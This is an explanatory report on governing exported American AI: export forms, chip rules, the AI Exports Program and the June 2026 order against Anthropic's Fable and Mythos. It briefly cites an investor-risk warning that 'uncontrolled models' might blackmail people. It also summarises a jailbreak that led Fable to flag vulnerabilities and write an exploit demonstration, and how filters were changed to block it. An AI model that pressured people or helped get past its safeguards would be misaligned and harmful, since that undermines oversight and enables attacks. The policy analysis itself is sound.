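# International AI governance and control over exported American AI systems

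## What has America exported, and what does controlling it mean?

International AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and institutions through which governments try to manage AI systems whose effects cross borders. Much of it now concerns American products. American companies design most of the chips that run advanced AI and make most of the strongest general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Hospitals, banks and ministries in other countries have come to rely on both.

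On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to block foreigners from its two newest Claude models, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist editorial carried by Singapore's Straits Times, concluded that access to the best AI anywhere may now depend on a decision in the White House. That is true of only some American AI, depending on the form in which it was exported and on what "control" means. People in this debate use the word for at least three different things.

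### The four forms of export

A developer trains a model by using thousands of specialised chips to process an enormous quantity of text and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has both the weights and chips to run them on can use the model without its developer. So an American company can export AI as chips, as a data centre it builds overseas, as a copy of the weights, or as a service that foreigners reach over the internet.

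A mid-sized European hospital might use an American model to draft discharge letters and summarise long patient files. It would almost certainly buy hosted access, which means that its staff send text to a model on the provider's servers and get text back. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hosted access: a consumer website, Claude.ai, and an interface (an API) through which developers build Claude into their own software. The hospital would use the API to connect the model to its records system. It would hold its patient files, the instructions it has written for the model, the connecting software and every answer it has saved, but no part of the model itself. The provider could alter the model, raise the price or, within minutes, close the account.

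Companies other than the provider may also be able to cut off access to an AI system. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. A hospital that buys Anthropic's models this way has its contract with the cloud company. Anthropic or the cloud company could end the service, and so could a government with authority over either.

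American firms have published several open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, including Meta's Llama family. Once a hospital has downloaded one, the developer cannot recall that copy, though it can stop publishing new versions or attach stricter licence terms to them. Customers never hold the weights of closed models, but a provider may still copy those weights to servers abroad, for example to Frankfurt to serve Europeans from nearby. A US rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped that May, required data-centre companies to track and report their worldwide deployment of closed weights and advanced chips, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains.

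Chips are the most tangible of the four. Once the hospital has a server full of Nvidia processors in its basement, the seller cannot easily take them back, or disable them remotely unless they were built to allow it. The seller still controls replacements, software updates and the next generation of hardware. Owning chips is also different from using them. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that an AI chip, unlike a missile, can be far from its user, since a company can build a data centre in one country and use it from another.

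The last case is a data centre that an American company builds abroad. The host country has authority over the land, the power supply and, as a last resort, physical access to the building. The American operator holds the administrator passwords and is subject to American law. A European firm that bought the same chips and ran the building itself would be in a much stronger position, but it would still need a licence from Washington if the chips fell under export controls, which require government permission to send goods or technology abroad. These controls also affect American firms. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that future controls on chips could limit where it and its partners build, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*.

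### What the hospital could keep running

Suppose the hospital loses hosted access to the model. The drafting tool stops working, and staff write letters by hand. Records, scanners and prescriptions still work, unless someone has made them depend on the model too. The hospital can switch to another provider, but it will have to retest all its instructions, because two models rarely respond to the same instruction in the same way. If the cut-off covers every American provider, the hospital can use only European or Chinese services or open-weight models. The cut-off applies to a service run by an American company even if its servers are in Frankfurt.

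Now suppose the hospital had been using a downloaded model on rented servers. It still has the weights if it kept a copy elsewhere, but the tool stops if the server company is American and has to obey the same order. Service resumes when the hospital finds another provider, which could take days or months depending on how much spare server capacity there is in Europe.

If the hospital kept both the weights and the chips in its own basement, it would notice nothing on Monday morning, and the model would keep giving the same kind of answers, possibly for years. Over time, though, the hospital would receive no new versions and no fixes from the developer for newly found flaws, the model's medical knowledge would become outdated, and there might be no lawful way to replace a burnt-out processor. The hospital would also have had to pay beforehand for hardware and for staff who know how to run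 it. It would probably have had to accept a weaker model too, since Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keep the weights of their best models to themselves. The Straits Times counts "good-enough" open-weight models as a real alternative for foreigners. That seems right for discharge letters, but less obviously so for the hospital's security team, which may face attackers with a better model.

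### Three meanings of control

When American officials talk about controlling AI exports, they mostly mean a government's power over who may use a system. Governments usually exercise this power through export licences, and the order of 12 June applied it to a hosted service. Control in this sense would let Washington decide whether the hospital may have the model at all.

Engineers usually use "control" differently, to mean an operator's power over what the system does. Developers exercise it through training and through safeguards, the refusals and automatic filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks involve misuse by people, but operators can also fail to control the system itself, and companies admit this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal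 summary of the risks Anthropic listed for investors, including uncertainty over how the company will prevent its models from causing harm and possible blackmail by "uncontrolled models". A hospital could have Washington's full permission to use a model, and the model could still send a patient's file to the wrong address.

In European and Asian capitals, "control" often refers to an importing country's power to keep its hospitals' systems running, choose among suppliers and set its own terms for the technology it depends on. Haefner (2026), in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, complains that too many executives pick a model without asking who ultimately controls it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers, countries with economic or diplomatic weight, cannot match the United States or China in AI alone but can together preserve "meaningful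 technological agency".

These three kinds of power often conflict. When the hospital moves from hosted access to downloaded weights, its country gains independence and Washington loses the ability to cut off access. The developer can no longer watch for suspicious requests or fix a jailbreak, because it does not run the hospital's copy. The hospital becomes the operator and can add its own filters, but a criminal group that downloads the same weights also becomes an operator and can remove the model's safeguards.

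Keeping a model on the developer's own servers has a drawback that is easier to miss. The developer may have a good reason for doing so, which is to detect and stop misuse, but its government can then order it to cut off foreign users. Safety researchers who favour hosted access are therefore also favouring foreign dependence on American goodwill, even if they don't want to. Some European advocates of open weights would secure the supply, but at the expense of the supplier's ability to intervene.

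The June order mixed the first two meanings of control. According to the Economist, it was prompted by a supposed jailbreak of Fable, one of the two models. A jailbreak is a failure of the operator's control, but the order restricted who could use the model. Barring foreigners does not repair a safeguard, and an American could have used the same jailbreak if Anthropic had kept the models on for Americans. The Economist suspected that the administration wanted the models off for everyone and used the wording about foreigners to achieve that.

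Power over users can also shrink each time it is used. Each cut-off gives foreign customers a reason to move to a supplier that the US government cannot command, so the next order affects fewer of them. But a country can become less dependent on one provider without any company loosening its safeguards, for example if the hospital keeps a tested contract with a second provider.

### Where the models, the computing power and the users are

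The hospital has few options because few suppliers exist outside American reach. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual AI Index. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so these counts are weak evidence about the most capable models. The gap between those models looked narrow in March 2026, when Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) had Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead of its Chinese competition. That comparison predates Fable and several later American releases, so it should not be used to describe the gap in December. The writer Dror Poleg, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, finds that American and Chinese models account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, which leaves very little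 for models from other countries.

Computing power is more unevenly distributed than model-making. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of it since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, including China's domestically made chips, and the remaining 18 per cent in all other countries. The Economist puts the American total at perhaps 15 times Europe's, which would give Europe around 5 per cent if the two estimates are compatible. The Chinese share is the least certain of these numbers, because smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggling through 2025 supplied roughly a third of China's computing power.

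Those figures show where the chips are, not who owns them. They count a Microsoft-owned data centre in Frankfurt as European. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The similarity to the 72 per cent above is a coincidence. An importing country that counts the chips on its territory will overstate how much computing power it could keep running in a dispute with Washington.

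There is also no large second source of chips. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But America also depends on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1 Research Development* (2026) notes that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The United States also needs Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits onto the silicon, according to the Economist.

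The foreign share of use is harder to establish. The Economist repeated a claim by Anthropic that 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas. In a September 2025 announcement, Anthropic put it at "nearly 80 percent", based on its research on Claude.ai. Anthropic (2025) found there that the United States accounted for 21.6 per cent of use, which leaves 78.4 per cent abroad, and that India ranked second. The figure was therefore sound when Anthropic published it, but only for the consumer website.

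The foreign share of use has probably fallen since then. Anthropic publishes an index that divides each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population. The American score in the 2025 data was 3.62, according to Windows Central's *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest*, which implies that the United States has about 6 per cent of that population. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) shows that the American score had passed Australia's 4.1 by February 2026. Multiplying 4.1 by 6 per cent gives an American share of at least about 24 per cent, and so a foreign share of at most about 76 per cent. "Roughly three-quarters" is therefore a safer figure than 80 per cent.

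India alone had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in early 2026, second only to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*.

Most of Anthropic's consumer users are outside the United States, but the country brought in nearly two-thirds of the company's sales in 2025, Reuters found in the draft prospectus. This is presumably because American businesses spend far more on the API than foreign consumers spend on subscriptions. On those figures, the company would lose most of its consumer audience and a little over a third of its revenue if foreign users were permanently banned.

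## Why does Washington both promote and restrict AI exports?

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department named 33 packages of AI products that American officials will help sell abroad. On the same day it filed a rule that requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The first announcement came from the department's International Trade Administration, which promotes exports, and the second from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which restricts them.

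Washington promotes AI exports mainly to compete with China. Alibaba and Huawei already sell "AI in a box", according to *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), a submission to the government by the Washington think tank CNAS. The companies claim that the box combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and ready-trained models, for customers without much technical skill. A ministry that buys one will train its staff on it and probably go back to the same supplier for the next version, so American officials want that ministry to start with American products.

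Washington restricts AI exports mainly because hospitals and armies can use the same chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists cyber-espionage, disinformation and better weapons of mass destruction among the dangers.

The two policies can work together as long as they concern different customers, but they conflict when both apply to the same one. For example, a Malaysian data-centre company might rent some of its machines to a firm in Beijing. If Washington refuses the company chips, it may buy from Huawei instead. If Washington approves the sale, the Beijing firm can use chips that it cannot lawfully buy.

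### From limits on countries to deals with them

The Biden administration tried to settle such cases with one worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule put countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Buyers in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Most other countries, from India and Brazil to Poland and Switzerland, faced a national limit equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. A government could double its country's limit by signing a security agreement with Washington. Data-centre companies with special approval could exceed the limit, and small orders did not count towards it.

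The rule also introduced an export control on model weights. Companies needed a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, a threshold hardly any model had reached at the time. BIS exempted open-weight models. The control applied to copies of the weights, so it did not stop foreigners from using a model over the internet.

The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports but also had other aims. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, described it as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with individual countries. It let allies buy freely and gave all other countries a reason to negotiate.

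The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. BIS promised not to enforce the rule but left it in its regulations until formally rescinding it with the rule of November 2026. This removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the specific control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

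For the eighteen months in between, Washington had no replacement for the system it had dropped. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in a neighbouring country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with a surge in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which analysts regularly ranked among the ten largest importers.

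Promotion became official policy on 23 July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for selling American AI to every country willing to join an American-led alliance, and also for stricter enforcement of chip controls. President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 the same day, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. It was meant to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The order's broader ambition, quoted by CyberScoop, was to see American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide.

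The programme's supporters care about standards because they expect American rules for using and developing AI to spread with the technology, as the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues. But they also want some restriction, and the same paper calls for "rigorous and consistent security rules" so that chips and cloud services do not end up with adversaries.

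### How a package wins American backing

The department launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 and published detailed rules the following April. They are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium, meaning a group of companies, has to offer a "full-stack" package with products or services in five layers:

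1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for a particular field, such as health care or farming.

For a foreign hospital, the layers could be rented servers, software that organises patient records, a language model, protection against intruders and a tool for drafting discharge letters. The customer does not have to buy every layer, but the consortium must be able to supply them all.

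These rules apply to "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that can apply without a particular buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one foreign deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) compares an on-demand offer to something "custom-made".

Each pre-set consortium needs an anchor member, an American company that submits the proposal and deals with the government. For each layer, the company that provides the largest share by value must also be a member. Foreign firms may join, but no member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", as defined in a 2026 defence law.

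The department also applies nationality tests to the package's contents. It presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. American design alone may not be enough to reach this threshold if TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The department can still reject a package that meets the threshold or approve one that falls short.

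Under a separate ownership test for models, Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the rights to a model. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports it, but not if its developer comes from a country of concern. The department will therefore reject a package built on a Chinese open-weight model even if an American company runs it.

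Other foreign companies can provide the main hardware or the AI model only in "exceptional cases", and only in a package for their home country. A French developer could supply the model in a package for France but not in one for Morocco. Under the rules, such a company is a "National Champion Enterprise", which is different from the American "AI national champions" that Washington reportedly plans to name.

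The Secretary of Commerce decides which packages are in the national interest, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The officials consider security risks, cybersecurity and the aims of the executive order, but they don't use a fixed scoring formula or rank the proposals against each other. Every package they judge to be in the national interest gets "designation", the programme's term for official backing.

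Designation can bring introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. It does not guarantee a licence or a loan, or require any foreign customer to buy. The department may also support an American competitor outside the programme.

### The first 33 packages

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department had aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, but it took twenty weeks from the deadline to publish its first list. By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program, because under a later executive order the department writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.

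The 33 packages have only 19 anchor companies because several companies lead more than one package. Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake are among the anchors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The business software company Salesforce also leads a package.

The Salesforce package, one example of what is on offer, runs on the company's own cloud system, on American infrastructure. Informatica manages the data, and AI agents use models from Salesforce or other developers (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). This looks like hosted access with extra services, so a foreign ministry that bought it would face the same risk of being cut off as the European hospital.

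### What Pax Silica adds

Washington also promotes its technology through Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025. It covers minerals and energy as well as chips, data centres and models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel were among the first to sign, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026. The signatories say they will work together to secure these supply chains, look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

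The America First Policy Institute calls these "economic security agreements", which makes them sound firmer than they are. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. It sets no chip quantities or penalties, doesn't oblige Washington to keep supplying any member, and leaves each government free to write its own export rules.

Membership gives little protection. Singapore had signed, but in November 2026 BIS still put it on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion, where chips sold may end up with someone else. The new rule also requires licences for shipments to the Emirates unless all the companies involved have prior approval, according to Holland & Knight.

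Qatar got better terms through a separate deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports an agreement to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips. If a chip costs about $40,000, even $20 billion would buy half a million, ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic limit for a country like Qatar. Although that rule has been repealed, Washington still has the leverage that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy saw in it. Washington now uses that leverage country by country, negotiating the limits with each government.

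### Where selling and restricting conflict

The November rule mainly targets rented computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Holland & Knight put the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use because it considers them a lesser threat.

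Exporters also need a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files certain reports. This exemption strongly affects what those countries can easily buy. If Malaysia's health ministry chooses one of the 33 packages, the chips can enter the country without a licence when Microsoft owns the data centre, but the exporter has to apply for one when a Malaysian company owns an identical data centre. Designation may speed up the decision, but Washington may still refuse the licence.

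From Washington's point of view, this is a sensible way to combine the two aims, because an American operator can watch for suspicious customers and has to obey American orders. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had similarly recommended that the government favour American-operated cloud services for exports to countries that are not close allies.

This solution reduces the buyer's independence. The easiest way for Malaysia to get American chips is now the one that gives it the least control over them. A ministry that cares mostly about price and quality may not mind, but one that worries about being cut off may prefer a weaker Huawei system that it hosts itself, which is the kind of sale the exports programme is supposed to prevent.

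How often buyers refused by Washington turn to China will depend on what China can supply. Huawei still produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia, so few customers could fill a large data centre with Chinese chips. For now, Washington can probably refuse big orders without losing many of them to Huawei. Smaller packages need few chips, and Chinese companies already design them for poorer markets. The argument from Chinese competition is therefore stronger for modest deals than for huge ones like Qatar's. The Institute for Progress has urged the government to accept packages of many sizes, arguing that data-centre-scale offers would exclude many developing countries.

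Frequent policy changes also make American products harder to sell. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to the export regulations. According to the National Law Review, BIS now says its rules have forbidden such sales to Chinese companies since 2023. A Malaysian operator that followed the old advice may therefore learn that it was breaking American law, and it has good reason to wonder whether BIS will stand by its current advice three years from now.

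According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, strict periods alternate with lax ones because politicians find it hard to hurt American chip companies for long. Export controls cost these companies billions of dollars in Chinese sales, and the United States relies on the same companies to stay ahead. The administration is also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

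### Would these sales have happened anyway?

A different criticism is that the exports programme may achieve very little. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat it as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Microsoft was going to win a contract in Thailand regardless, a diplomat who helps it gains nothing for the United States and has less time for a country about to choose Huawei.

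The programme's rules partly support this criticism. Pre-set consortia do not have to name a buyer, they can aim at any foreign market, and the department does not make them compete for a limited number of places. Many of the anchors are also large companies with established foreign businesses. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

However, applicants must identify their foreign competitors in each market, and the rules favour proposals for places where American help could change a buyer's choice between American technology and that of a country of concern. This is close to the test that Winter-Levy and Tawil would presumably want, but it is only one consideration, and officials can approve a package that does not meet it.

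The administration has defended the programme by pointing to its popularity. David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said in July that the 78 applications were three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). He called it "a race America has to win". William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, justified the programme more fully in an April U.S. Department of Commerce statement, citing American jobs and building the world's AI infrastructure on American technology.

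Neither official's argument really answers the objection. The number of applications shows that companies like free government support, but not that any foreign customer will change its mind. A list of contracts that American companies won against Chinese bidders after officials stepped in would be better evidence, but it is too early for that.

Staffing could matter more than the selection rules. Officials at the same July event warned that the Commerce and State Departments had too few people for their growing commercial work. If they are right, 33 packages may already be more than American diplomats can actively promote. On-demand applications, which opened on 30 November, might be a better use of their time. Each one starts from a specific deal, so officials can ask what the customer would buy without American help.

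### What the new Congress may change

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027, and lawyers expect it to watch chip exports closely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of "intense congressional oversight". Holland & Knight describe growing scrutiny from both parties, which suggests the pressure does not depend on which party holds the majority.

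Congress could help most by settling whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing. The export control law of 2018 clearly lets BIS restrict shipments of chips, but it is less clear that BIS can require a foreign company to get a licence for a service it provides with chips it already owns. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. A data-centre company that challenged the November rule in court could cite that support against the government.

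If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill in its last weeks, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. A new law could give the rule a stronger legal basis, or it could narrow it. Congress could also hold hearings on the Qatar deal, or pay for more staff to review licences and promote exports.

The new members will have little time to prepare. The public can comment on the rule until mid-January. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by mid-February or risk losing access to future American chips.

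## What did the June 2026 order on Claude do, and was it lawful?

For eighteen days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence from the US Commerce Department before it could release its two newest models to any foreigner. The department had mostly used such orders to keep chips out of China, and its published advice was that using software on someone else's server is not an export. The order therefore raised the question of whether the US government can lawfully cut off foreign customers of hosted American models.

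### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

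At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those who lived in the United States and worked for Anthropic. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

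Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding. The company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. A hospital using one of these to draft discharge letters would have noticed no change unless its software automatically switched to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out this risk.

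Anthropic may have done more than the letter required. It told customers that the government wanted it "to suspend all access" by foreigners. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists what the letter covered: sending a model out of the United States, sending it between foreign countries, transferring it within one, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil. None of these plainly describes typing a question into a chatbot. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

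Still, with ninety minutes and a threat of prosecution, Anthropic had little reason to risk relying on the narrower reading. Lutnick probably did mean the order to cover ordinary use, because two weeks later he sent Anthropic a list of the organisations whose staff could use Mythos again.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began with researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They found a way to prompt Fable to point out software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. The government learned of their report, and officials contacted Anthropic on 12 June, a few hours before the letter.

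David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, publicly gave the administration's version of events. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks also claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had used export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate.

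Anthropic said there was very little to fix. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic was less dismissive in its second account, on 30 June. It acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from its first statement. By then, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration. Those eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company.

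If those tests are right, the order denied attackers nothing, since they could have used Kimi. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they show only that this particular use of the jailbreak produced nothing special. The government had reason to ask how much further the technique might have gone against a model that was the same as Mythos apart from its safeguards, and the tests didn't measure that.

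Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Its answer is that Amazon's technique got into that margin but not past it, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The company has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on added capability. Sacks would presumably score it much higher, and nobody else can check either score without the report.

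Anthropic has some outside support, though none of it settles the matter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They know the subject well, but their profession was also losing a tool it wanted to use.

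Accounts of the release conflict. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved it. Axios reported that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to 9to5Mac. Relations were already bad because the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out. This history gave officials a good reason to publish their evidence, though it does not show that they invented the danger.

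They did not publish it. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy, and in it Lutnick did not explain what Fable could do for a foreign intelligence service. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him twelve questions in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked which tests the department relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. Outsiders know Amazon's report mainly from what the two sides have said about it.

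### How the order ended

Anthropic did not go to court. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, and it trained a new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report. The filter stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic, but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

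On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos, but a French power company could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained under the original restriction.

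He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. In the withdrawal letter he recorded three undertakings by the company, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models";
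- to tell the government about any malicious activity.

The second undertaking matters most, because it covers future models and continues after the order that produced it. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models, to supply computing power for their research and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It says some of this continues work it was already doing. It is unclear what would happen if the company broke these promises, but Lutnick could presumably send another letter.

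### A slower launch for GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction without receiving an order. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order letting developers voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Officials had not yet worked out the procedures when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

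OpenAI agreed, and started the limited release on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to the arrangement as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that he did not mind extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI announced that the general release would follow on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when a source described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

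That correctly describes the executive order, but OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor's best models off the market. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that companies that ignore the voluntary route now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A company that hears this from its export regulator will probably treat the next request almost as an instruction.

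### What the law counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of products with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as instructions for making a chip.

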